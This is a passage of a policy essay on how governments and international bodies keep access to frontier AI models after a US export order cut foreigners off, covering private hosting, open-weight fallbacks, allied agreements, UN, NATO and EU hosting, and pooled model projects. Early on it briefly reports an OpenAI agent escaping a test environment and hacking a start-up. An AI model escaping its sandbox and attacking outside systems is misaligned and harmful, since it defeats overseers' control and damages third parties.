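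A government also has good reason not to leave the decision to the developer. Anthropic had just filed to go public, and it would lose money and customers in a recall. Amazon also stood to lose from a recall, which makes its warning harder to dismiss. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided they follow a transparent process set out in law.

Barring every foreigner is crude, but the alternative was to decide overnight which foreign customers could keep a dangerous model from an adversary. An allied ministry may be trustworthy and still have a compromised network. Foreign developers can also use remote access to distil a model, and Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Transferring the weights adds a further risk because nobody can reliably recall them if a serious flaw emerges. A supplier state could therefore reasonably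 sell an ally remote access but refuse to let it host the model.

Later events strengthened the general case. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked a technology start-up. A Democrat and a Republican in Congress then introduced a bill to give the government a "kill switch" for AI, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

The case for this particular order is weaker. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about those users. But it calls a licence requirement for every foreigner in every country unprecedented. The ban also deprived cybersecurity defenders of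 the models, and more than 100 researchers in the field publicly objected that it was hampering their work.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Members of both parties pressed him on how the bureau makes decisions, and one complained that major policies increasingly arrive in private letters to single companies.

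Americans had ways to challenge the order. Members of Congress wrote to the department on 18 June to ask which laws it was relying on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and an Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. Citizens of Canada or Japan could ask their own governments to protest, but they could not vote out the officials who had made the decision.

### What private hosting protects against

A country can lose access because of a supplier's commercial decision as well as a foreign government's order. Merchant points out that AI companies are young and still changing their products and policies. They may raise prices once customers find it hard to leave, or favour larger markets when computing power is short. The table compares a remote service with the two kinds of model that a government can host itself.

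| What goes wrong | Remote service | Closed weights on the government's machines | Open weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier switches off the service | Access stops at once | The model keeps running if the key to its weights is on site | The model keeps running |
| The supplier raises prices or rations capacity | The government pays more or waits | The problem arises at the next contract or transfer | The model itself costs nothing more |
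| The supplier refuses a new version | The government uses older versions while the supplier still offers them | The government keeps its old version | The government keeps its old version and can look for another developer's |
| Another company or state withholds chips or patches | The supplier has less capacity to share | Existing machines run, but cannot expand and become less secure | Existing machines run, but cannot expand and become less secure |
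| The supplier's home state orders a halt | Access stops when the supplier complies | The installed copy can keep running, but updates and supplier support stop | The installed copy keeps running, but new releases may stop |

Private hosting would have prevented the failure in June, because a ministry with a working copy of Mythos on its own machines, run by its own staff, could have kept using it throughout the 18 days. A data centre on national territory would not have been enough if Anthropic or Amazon still controlled the service, because the US government could have ordered the operator to cut off access. Merchant adds that the host country could use its own jurisdiction to resist such an order, but might not succeed.

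Getting a copy of the weights is harder, because American export law covers transferring weights more clearly than using a model remotely. The Commerce Department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treat remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it did not already apply. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the company has arguably "released" nothing to someone who sends a prompt, because that person never sees the weights or source code, but handing over the weights probably does count as a release.

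If a court struck down the June order on this reasoning, remote users would be safer, but a government waiting for model weights would gain little. A government waiting for chips would also gain little, since the department has already used is-informed letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A government that hosts a model privately does not need permission for each query, but it may still need permission for every new version and every new rack of hardware.

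### Why an installed model loses value

The copy that Merchant calls a depreciating asset works as well in its third year as on its first day. It loses value only because other people get better models. The loss matters most in work against an adversary, such as a bank's search for flaws in its own software.

The loss also depends on what a government could download for free. Suppose the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by *L* months. About *L* months after its release, a closed model that receives no updates will be no better than the best open one. If the government takes *s* months to test and install the closed model, it benefits from the better performance for only *L* − *s* months. With a nine-month gap and three months of security checks, each transfer gives the government a better model for six months. The gap varies between tasks and may widen. A wider gap would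 make each transfer more valuable and a refusal more harmful.

Private hosting protects well against a sudden shutdown but only weakly against a lasting policy of exclusion. The 18-day cut-off in June would have done a private host very little harm, because an installed model loses almost nothing in so short a time. A refusal lasting two years could leave the host with a model worse than one its adversaries can download.

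### Managed dependence

Merchant's plan for Australia aims to make its dependence on the United States harder to exploit. She sets two goals: access to the same models that Americans can use, and reliable American-supplied computing inside Australia for sensitive work. She would pursue them through three layers of agreement:

- **With the US government.** Australia would seek a technology agreement that names frontier AI access as a priority and exempts it from American export controls on the models. The AUKUS defence pact offers a precedent, because Washington certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own and then allowed licence-free defence trade.
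- **With the AI developers.** Memoranda would promise government agencies prompt access to new models, including on classified systems, and fair treatment for Australian businesses. Britain's memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit each developer to deploying AI within government, but cover secure provision only in part and say nothing about the wider market.
- **With the data-centre companies.** Australia would offer land, energy and planning approval in return for commitments on capacity, continuity and price.

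As written, these agreements would not have kept Mythos running on 12 June. A developer's memorandum cannot override an export order, and a data-centre company cannot serve a model that its developer has withdrawn. Even an exemption for Australia might have failed, because Anthropic could not tell which users were exempt. The list of 26 June worked better because it named organisations, which a supplier can identify by their accounts. An ally that wants protection should therefore negotiate both a legal exemption and an arrangement to serve named institutions on separate systems, tested in advance.

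Merchant expects Australia to win such terms through what she calls cooperative leverage, the bargaining power of an ally whose loss would hurt the United States. An asset gives this leverage if the AI industry needs it, engineers cannot design around it and few other countries can supply it. China produces 98% of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips, so a second Australian refinery could give Australia a large share of the supply from outside China. Merchant also proposes that Australia host data centres that train American models and specialise in security tests that use intelligence shared within the Five Eyes alliance.

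She rejects threats to withhold these assets because their value to the United States depends on trust. That is plausible for Australia, whose security depends on the alliance, but trust did not get any ally an exemption in June. Such leverage works better against a calculated withdrawal, such as cutting off AI during a trade dispute, because officials then have time to consider the consequences. It is less likely to stop an order issued on a Friday evening in response to an alarming security report.

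### Importing AI while building bargaining power

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, also advises middle powers to import frontier AI. In *Import Imperatives*, written before the order, he distinguishes three dangers that need different remedies. Suppliers may gradually raise prices, which a government can resist by building applications that work with several models. They may ration supply, as oil exporters do, which makes it worth buying from data centres in several countries. They may also cut a country off completely, and for that case Leicht recommends secure domestic systems for national-security work and support for a developer somewhat behind the frontier, such as France's Mistral, as a shared European reserve.

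Using several American suppliers protects a customer from a dispute with one company, but much less from a decision by the US government. In June, a ministry that used Fable through interchangeable software could have switched the same night to GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model. But it could not have moved up to GPT-5.6 two weeks later, because the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict that model as well.

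Leicht called a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would destroy the exporting country's credibility for a long time. The administration imposed a narrower cut-off despite the likely damage to American credibility. This does not refute Leicht, because the cut-off covered two models and ended quickly.

Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues argued in October that how much leverage a country will need depends on how quickly frontier AI advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four scenarios, which they call "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Chokepoint World".

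In Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly and a few American companies stay far ahead. Rivals cannot copy their systems because the companies have learned to block distillation and the United States has kept its lead in chips. National security agencies then press for tighter limits on access as the models' cyber and military abilities grow. Allied governments might negotiate access for some of their agencies, but the public would get little. A country's best protection would be control of something that the AI supply chain needs.

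This framework helps explain why June was frightening but not disastrous. Progress was fast, but GPT-5.5 and other models remained available and were good enough for most work. The same 18 days would have hurt far more if the gap had been much larger. Winter-Levy and his colleagues conclude that control of a chokepoint is useful in almost every scenario and most valuable in the most dangerous ones. Leicht and Winter-Levy have also written together in favour of exporting American AI to allies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

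In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested that a country able to build about a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in one to two years could ask a developer for equal access in return. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues that this would leave Europe worse off, because it would give American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks while tying its own industry more closely to them. Her objection is strongest when the country provides these benefits first and receives only a promise of access in return. The host country has some leverage if it can legally redirect the data centre's machines to other users when access stops, but very little if the American owner decides what runs on them.

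### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model already running on a ministry's own servers would have been unaffected by the June order. Anthropic's tests suggest that a fallback would have been more useful than its critics expect. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that reproduced Amazon's findings, so users without Fable had an alternative outside American control for at least that task. Moonshot has released earlier Kimi models with open weights.

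But those findings were minor, and no open model matched Mythos at the hardest work of finding and exploiting flaws. Merchant argues that a lagging model therefore has no strategic use, because it is too weak to replace frontier models when access is restricted, and importing is cheaper when access is open. This is a good argument against spending billions on a national model, but a weaker one against keeping a free model installed as a fallback, which only has to keep essential services running through an interruption. For example, a tax office that loses its best model for 18 days still needs one that can read forms.

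Open models would be a weaker fallback if developers stopped releasing strong ones. Leicht acknowledges that Chinese companies might keep releasing them to undercut American rivals, but they could stop once other countries relied on them, and many governments would not trust Chinese models with sensitive work. A ministry can reduce the risk by downloading good models when they appear and having its staff use them regularly.

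### Trading safety commitments for assured access

Assured access is a commitment by a supplier state or company to keep a model available on agreed terms. Buyers would find it easier to obtain this commitment if they addressed the supplier's security concerns. An allied government could protect the weights to an agreed standard, check who uses the model, report misuse and accept inspections. In return, the United States would promise not to cut off its access without good cause. Frazier's tiered agreements and the AUKUS exemption apply the same principle, with Frazier's giving better technology to partners that accept more transparency. Chatham House suggests a commercial version, in which countries trade specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power.

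Anthropic's settlement with the Commerce Department is the closest working example. The company promised early access for government testers, rapid reports of jailbreaks and staff for joint research, and the department lifted its controls. The US government will evidently trade access for safety commitments. But Anthropic took on continuing duties while Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed, so an ally offered the same terms would have very little assurance that its access would last.

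Allies have other reasons to doubt promises of continued access. The United States signed a technology agreement with Britain, then suspended it over unrelated trade issues. Forethought, a research organisation that favours helping the United States compete with China in return for continued access, admits that securing this access is the hard part, because it is unclear what Britain could do if Washington withheld it. In his summary of an interview with Leicht, Reed (2026) points out that the United States would keep the stronger bargaining position and an incentive to move allies' industries to America. A promise of access is most likely to fail when allies need it most, because a frontier model becomes more valuable to its owner as the model's military and economic power grows.

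The United States has its own reasons to make a believable offer. Rozenshtein notes that a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry, and customers who fear another order have a reason to pay for alternatives. He wants Congress to set standards and a process for restricting frontier models. A statute would bind later officials more firmly than a letter that the commerce secretary can revise at will, though Congress could still change the law.

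No American government is likely to give up its emergency power, and it probably should not, for security reasons. An ally could still ask for limits on how Washington uses that power. An agreement could require written reasons for any emergency order, a short time limit, and review by a joint panel with access to the classified evidence. It could also let models already installed in secure government facilities keep running during a dispute, unless the danger came from those facilities. This last term would be the most valuable because the ally would still have the model while the two governments argued.

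## What changes when an international organisation hosts the model

Several international organisations already host AI models privately. NATO has bought an air-gapped system that includes Google's Gemini, the United Nations has put open-weight models in its own data centre, and EU institutions host some of the models their staff use. International organisations need the same chips and software as governments, but they cannot rely on their own police and taxes to guard and fund their servers. They need a host country to protect the building, treaties to keep courts and officials out, and members willing to pay.

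### NATO's system in Poland

In November 2025, the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks, signed a contract for the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud. Google Cloud (2025) announced that the system would handle classified work for the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where NATO and Ukrainian staff study the war with Russia. Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* gives the centre's full strength as no more than 74 people. The package includes Gemini and machine translation but may not include everything in Google's online version. Google called the contract "multi-million dollar" but did not publish the price or a timetable.

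Several parts of NATO share control of the system. The agency holds the contract, and the centre in Poland uses the service but reports to a NATO command in Norfolk, Virginia. Google promises that the data will stay under the agency's direct control and "within NATO's sovereign territory". Sovereign territory belongs to NATO's member states rather than to NATO, and the alliance's privileges in Poland come from treaties that Poland signed.

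The United States is a member of NATO, which decides by consensus, and also has jurisdiction over Google. If the United States fell out with its allies, the installed copy of Gemini could keep running, but NATO would probably get no new versions. Breaking Defense cites a report by RUSI, a London defence institute, which found little agreement among NATO members on what counts as a "sovereign" cloud. Their conflicting rules delay purchases, a problem a single government can settle by order.

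### Open-weight and rented models at the United Nations

The UN has tried a cheaper form of hosting. In *Building a Sovereign GenAI Stack for the United Nations*, Segovia, an engineer at the chip maker Intel, describes a system that Intel installed in the UN's data centre. It began with two of Meta's Llama models, one with 1 billion weights that runs on ordinary processors and one with 8 billion that runs on a graphics chip. The UN's team later added Mistral's models and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. Staff log in through a private network, and their prompts stay inside it.

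The larger Llama model easily fits on one AI chip, but it is far weaker than a frontier model. Intel sells the processors. Segovia calls the project a success but gives no figures for accuracy or use.

Other UN systems run on commercial clouds. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Digital & Technology Network* report (2025) records an October 2025 meeting at which officials demonstrated a chatbot, built on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, that searches UN documents and voting records. The UN refugee agency said there that it builds its AI agents mainly on Microsoft technology.

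The agencies also share a technology provider, the UN International Computing Centre (UNICC), which has 136 partners and clients. Its private cloud for sensitive data, UNIQCloud, opened in January 2025 and runs on open-source software. Participating organisations help oversee it and approve its costs, according to UNICC's *Biennial Report 2024-2025*. The centre worked with 13 UN agencies to build UNifyHR, a chatbot that answers questions about personnel rules.

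In 2025 UNICC added an AI Hub, which offers advice, training and shared tools. *A New Artificial Intelligence Hub to Accelerate AI Deployment* (2025) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the hub's technical partners. UN bodies and member states can test models in the hub's "sandbox", but UNICC describes it only as cloud-based, and access to supercomputers is still "coming soon". A shared service like this can save each agency from building its own, but whether it is private hosting depends on who controls the machines.

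The UN Development Programme (UNDP) is helping governments to host AI themselves. In August 2026 it announced pilots with DFINITY, a Swiss-based foundation whose technology spreads applications across many machines instead of running them in one company's cloud. UNDP planned to choose five countries within about a month, probably in Latin America, Africa and Asia, and to build each project around a problem its government had proposed. Sabin (2026) reports in *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants* that one possible project would analyse medical scans from about 200,000 patients while the state kept control of the data. UNDP will judge the pilots on cost, ease of use and whether officials think them worth expanding. It should also test whether a government could later leave DFINITY.

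### AI models inside the EU institutions

The European Commission has gone further than the UN in hosting AI for its own staff. Its research centre has offered staff a platform called GPT@JRC since 2023, and more than 10,000 people have access, according to *The Proof Is in the Eating*. A general assistant, GPT@EC, followed in October 2024. It offers several models for material of different sensitivity, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches new general purpose AI tool* (2024). Some of the models run on the Commission's servers and others on Microsoft's or Amazon's servers in Europe.

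The Commission also provides GPT@EC to other EU bodies. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, lets staff use it to edit letters, research law and summarise documents, but not to decide complaints. *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* (2025) is the Ombudsman's data-protection record of this pilot. It lists one model in use, OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, but also says that staff may use "only" in-house models. These statements conflict if "in-house" has its ordinary meaning, so an outsider can't be sure from the record whether a complaint passed through an American company's servers.

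The Commission's newer platform, AI@EC, runs entirely on infrastructure the Commission manages. The Commission could not use a public cloud because its sensitive but unclassified data may not leave EU-controlled machines. The case study *AI@EC*, by deepset, the German company that supplied the software, counts 316 AI applications in use or ready for release. The Commission plans to move GPT@EC onto the platform.

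In July 2026 the European Parliament was testing a service that runs Llama, Mistral Small and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS on its own systems and also connects to ChatGPT and Claude, which run on outside systems, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*. Users choose a model based on how sensitive the task is. About a fifth of the Parliament's staff already use AI daily. The Parliament wants to stop members and their assistants from pasting draft laws into public chatbots.

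An organisation can also adapt a model to its own work. Slator (2026) reported that the Commission's translators released a model in July 2026 that they had built by training the open-weight model Mixtral on EU texts in many languages. National administrations can download and run it without asking the Commission again.

### Territory, immunity and money

If someone breaks into a ministry's data centre, the state can send its police and prosecute the intruder. The UN has guards but no criminal courts of its own, so it has to rely on the country where the servers are. It also needs protection from that country, whose police could otherwise search the building.

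The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations provides much of this protection. It makes UN premises and archives inviolable and shields UN property from search, confiscation and other interference "wherever located and by whomsoever held". Nobody can sue the UN in a national court unless the UN waives its immunity. Other organisations have their own treaties with different terms.

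The words "by whomsoever held" should cover UN data on a cloud company's server, but a court order under a law such as the US CLOUD Act goes to the company, so the UN can claim immunity only if it learns of the order in time. In May 2026, the UN's technology chiefs discussed risks of using the cloud, including limited enforcement of UN immunities, foreign access to data and suspension of services because of sanctions, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Digital & Technology Network (DTN) Session Report* (2026). Private hosting helps with the first two risks because an investigator would have to approach the UN itself.

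Immunity is much less useful against a supplier that stops selling. The convention forbids states from seizing the UN's servers, but it does not require a company to provide software updates or a new model. An organisation needs good contracts, alternatives and money to secure those.

Members fund the organisation and can pay late or attach conditions. The United States alone is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget. The Computing Centre instead charges its clients for what they use. This makes it less exposed to any one government, but it still depends on agencies whose own budgets come from members. The technology chiefs proposed joint purchasing, which would spread the cost, along with data centres in neutral countries and applications that can move between clouds. They also discussed a target of 5% open-source software across the UN system, which shows that most agencies are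 far from running everything themselves.

### Estonia's data embassy

A treaty can protect servers abroad even when they belong to a state rather than an international organisation. Estonia keeps many of its public records only in digital form, and a cyberattack or an invasion could destroy them. In 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important databases in a Luxembourg government data centre. Luxembourg treats the rooms holding these copies much like an embassy. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission, and the equipment and data are immune from search and seizure. Estonia controls the systems, while Luxembourg provides the building, power and physical security.

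An international organisation could use the same kind of agreement to host a model. The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC) reports that it is already discussing a data centre in Luxembourg and access to the country's supercomputers. An agreement to host a model could include additional terms that AI requires, such as a guaranteed electricity supply and permission to import replacement chips.

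However, Estonia's agreement binds only the two states that signed it. It stops Luxembourg's police from taking the servers, but it could not stop the United States from ordering an American company to withhold an update. It also would not make Luxembourg wealthy or strong enough to defend the building against a determined attacker. A data embassy is most useful for a model that its owner can run without outside help.

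### US sanctions on the International Criminal Court

A treaty can do little to ensure that a supplier keeps serving an international organisation, as the International Criminal Court in The Hague has learned. The Court tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, and the United States is not a member. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on the Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after judges issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies may not provide services to people under such sanctions, and Khan lost access to his Microsoft email.

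Microsoft's account differs from many newspaper reports. In June 2025 the company said that it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and that it had never suspended its services to the Court as a whole. Heise's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft* says that Microsoft blocked Khan's email. Both accounts agree that a sanctioned official lost the service, and that was enough to alarm the Court. Digital Watch's *ICC to replace Microsoft Office with European open-source platform* reports that the Court later confirmed it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

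By September 2026 the International Criminal Court had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cited the *Financial Times*. Thirteen of the Court's staff were under sanctions by then. But Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that it was Microsoft that ended the relationship, because of American restrictions.

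According to Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), the United States imposed sanctions on the Court itself on 9 October and gave it and its supporters six months to respond. The Court called the measures an "assault on the rule of law", according to AFP's *US sanctions* (2026). In November, Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026) reported that the sanctions were seriously hampering the Court's daily work, partly by blocking services from Microsoft. If both this report and the September reports were right, the Court had replaced its office software but still needed Microsoft for something else.

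European suppliers can leave too. ProcoliX, a Dutch company that provided cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the Court in September, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), which attributes such departures to fear of American sanctions. A European-owned supplier may be beyond the reach of an American court order but still depend on American customers, banks or software.

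The Court was using ordinary office software, but an AI service would be exposed in the same way. If the Court hosted an open-weight model itself, it would be protected against losing a cloud contract, but its other problems would remain. Nieuws.nl reports that the Court paid staff months in advance and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance. An organisation under full sanctions would also struggle to buy spare chips or hire outside engineers.

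Few organisations face this much hostility, and most have the United States as a member. But in an interview with Anderson (2026), *The US administration may see the ICC as an institutional pilot*, the scholar Benjamin Thorne suggested that the US administration may see the Court as a test case for other institutions. An organisation that might have to rule against a powerful state should therefore plan for that state's suppliers to leave, and the plan should also cover its European suppliers.

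### The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan

An international organisation can also keep a reserve for its members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, owns about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium stored at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan, roughly enough for the full core of one large reactor. Kazakhstan guards the site under an agreement with the IAEA. Governments and an American charity paid for the reserve with about $150 million in voluntary contributions.

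An IAEA member may buy fuel from the bank if exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply and it can't get any on the market or from another state. It must have an agreement that lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear material, and must pay the market price. The IAEA's board set these conditions in advance and its director general applies them, so a supplier state cannot refuse the fuel just because it dislikes the buyer. The bank also gives countries one less reason to build enrichment plants, which can make material for bombs.

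A "model bank" would hold weights that members could run if their supplier cut them off. As with uranium, it would need an owner, a willing host country and rules agreed before any crisis. But weights differ from uranium in ways that make such a bank both easier and harder to run:

- **Copies don't run out.** The bank could supply every member at once and still have the original. But if one recipient leaked the weights, nobody could recall them, and the supplier would lose its product.
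- **Models fall behind.** Uranium bought ten years ago still works as well as new fuel. A model bank would need regular deposits of newer models.
- **Recipients need chips.** A country with a reactor already has somewhere to use the fuel, but a country cut off from a remote AI service may have no data centre that can run the weights.
- **Suppliers have less reason to sell.** The IAEA bought its uranium from companies that sell it routinely. Developers of closed-weight models rarely let their weights out of their control, and the supplier state may forbid it.

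Open-weight models avoid the last problem, but a bank of files that anyone can already download adds little beyond safe storage. The comparison with the fuel bank fits a reserve of computing power better. An organisation could keep chips in a member country, load them with the best open-weight models and rent them to any member that lost its usual service. Chips, unlike copies of weights, are limited in supply, so the organisation would need rules for which country comes first when two are cut off in the same week. Joint ownership by a smaller group of states would raise the same question.

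### Who answers for the model's mistakes

Suppose a UN agency's model misreads a family's documents and staff remove the family from a list for food aid. If a national ministry had made this mistake, the family could usually complain to an ombudsman, write to a member of parliament or go to court. But the family cannot sue the UN agency in a national court unless the UN waives its immunity, and they have no vote in any body that controls the agency.

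The 1946 convention requires the UN to provide another way of settling private-law disputes, but the UN largely decides which claims qualify. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. The UN apologised later that year and promised an aid programme, which its members only partly funded. The family on the food-aid list would have a much smaller claim and less legal help than the Haitian victims.

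International organisations have immunity for good reason, since a government could otherwise use its own courts to punish an agency for exposing famine or abuse. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights tried to balance this protection against claimants' access to a court, holding that courts should consider whether a claimant has a reasonable alternative to suing the organisation. But in 2013 it upheld the UN's immunity over the Srebrenica massacre even though the victims' relatives had no such alternative.

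The EU shows that an international body can accept more responsibility. Its treaties make it liable for damage its institutions cause, and people can sue it in its own courts. Anyone who thinks the European Ombudsman's office has mishandled their personal data can also complain to the European Data Protection Supervisor. Whether an organisation accepts this kind of responsibility matters more than which model it chooses. Any UN agency that uses AI in decisions about people could create an independent panel with the power to see the records, order a correction and award compensation, without giving up immunity in national courts.

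Such a panel would need to know what the model had been asked. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission encrypts GPT@EC prompts, keeps users' interactions for 90 days and records who obtains the decryption keys. Authorised Commission staff can gain access when they need it, but the record does not provide for member states to have the same access. Ninety days is short for someone who may not learn of a mistake until months later, so an agency should keep the records of a decision for as long as a person can challenge it.

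Member governments have a claim to see the logs because they pay for the system. But a government could learn from a human rights investigator's prompts which of its officials had talked, and one NATO ally could learn another's secrets from NATO's prompts. It would be safer to give full access to auditors who answer to the members jointly, and let each government see the findings. The organisations that use UNIQCloud oversee it, which protects their independence but gives governments and the public less direct oversight.

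Someone also has to approve each use before it starts. At the Commission, a board of legal, technical and policy experts reviews AI projects, according to deepset. The European Parliament has weaker rules. Members do not have to disclose that AI wrote an amendment, and committee chairs were still asking for guidelines in July. At the UN, a survey of 23 organisations found that many lacked clear accountability and consistent oversight of AI. A year-long review of the Computing Centre recommended clarifying its governance, its legal position and its leaders' reporting lines, according to the UN Chief Executives Board. Someone harmed by an AI system might therefore struggle to find out whether the agency, the centre or a software supplier was responsible.

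The public can sometimes obtain an organisation's rules on AI even when it can't see the logs. In *I would like access to Guidelines for staff*, Le Borgne used the EU's access-to-documents law to obtain the Commission's internal guidance on AI. The UN has no equivalent law that binds the whole system.

### Hosting for an organisation's own work and power over states

NATO, the UN and the EU institutions host these models to help their own staff. Hosting them gives these organisations no new authority over their members. Using Gemini does not let NATO give Poland orders it could not give before, and the Commission's power to regulate AI companies comes from EU law, whatever software its officials use.

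A model can still strengthen powers that an organisation already has. The UN Chief Executives Board reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, has identified more than 160 possible uses of AI across its lending and its regular reviews of members' economies. A chatbot that helps an economist find statistics is an office tool. But if a model's analysis persuades the IMF to demand a spending cut as a condition of a loan, people in the borrowing country may lose services, and their government needs to be able to examine and challenge the analysis.

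Supplying models to members creates a different kind of power. If ten countries relied on a UN reserve of chips, whoever decided which countries qualified would have some of the leverage that a supplier state has now. The IAEA's board limited this power by setting the conditions for supplying nuclear fuel before anyone needed it. None of these hosting arrangements gives an organisation the authority to inspect national data centres or order a state to switch off a model. States would have to grant that authority separately.

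## How several states could own and run a model together

In pooled hosting, several states run a model privately under shared ownership and decision rules. They could host a model someone else trained or train one themselves. Either way, the owners must agree on who pays, who holds the weights, who may use the model, and how many of them must consent to start or stop it. They also need rules for when one of them leaves.

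### Four plans for a shared frontier model

Under two recent plans, members would build a frontier model without the United States, so that they depend less on that country. Two other plans would give allies a share in a US-led project.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., November 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing power but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. The paper, whose 29 co-authors include the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, argues that such countries otherwise have to depend on American or Chinese models or fall behind. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and a few core sites would do most of the work under managers who can act quickly. The founders would decide whether to license the finished model to members, run it for them centrally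 or release its weights. The *Blueprint* assumes licensing only for illustration and leaves open this choice, which is the main question about control.

A companion article on the OECD's AI site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Members would share the large fixed cost of training, and each would then run the model as much as its own users need.

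Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) proposes a much larger plan, prompted by the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. The European Union, Canada and Australia would start the project. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, since Leicht doubts they would risk their relations with Washington now. The governments would fund and own a company that otherwise works like a private AI laboratory. Each government would appoint a "project czar", a politician of ministerial rank, to deal with the company. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without getting full votes. Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years.

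The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the American government, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, for which allies shared the costs and received different levels of technology according to what they paid. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Allies could use the model online, or licensed bodies in each country could receive the weights and adapt them. The American government would make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave.

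*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) bases its design on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The project would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found the project and agree not to train frontier models outside it. Companies and other countries could buy shares, but companies would get no votes. Forethought presents the design as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong.

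| | Abecassis and colleagues | Leicht | Belfield | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Bridge powers, with no fixed list | The EU, Canada and Australia first | The United States, its democratic allies and companies | Nine founders, including the United States; others may buy in |
| Who pays | Members, in money or in kind | Mainly the members' treasuries | Governments and companies | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares |
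| Who controls the weights | The founders would decide | The publicly owned company | The partnership, and perhaps licensed bodies in member states | The project, with encrypted parts split among the founders |
| Who may use the model | Members, probably under licence | Members' governments and industries first | Members, online or through licensed bodies | Members, and on restricted terms other states that stop training frontier models |
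| Who decides | Managers whom member states oversee | The company's leaders, in contact with the czars | The American government | Shareholding states, by weighted vote |

Belfield compares his plan with private and purely national projects on seven qualities. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, not measurements. His history also includes a warning for allies. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, but the United States shut them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

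### What governments have agreed so far

Existing agreements are far more modest. In early 2026, Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, a political commitment to work together on AI and computing infrastructure and to depend less on foreign technology. The alliance did not create a jointly owned model.

In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, a British and a Norwegian minister promise to "explore" cooperation in six areas. One is "secure and resilient commercial hosting" of national computing resources and public services, which means using companies' data centres and does not imply joint ownership by the two states. Their AI safety bodies would exchange knowledge and good practice on testing, but the statement mentions joint development and testing only for military AI. It creates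 no legal obligations, although Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the governments hope to follow it with a more specific memorandum.

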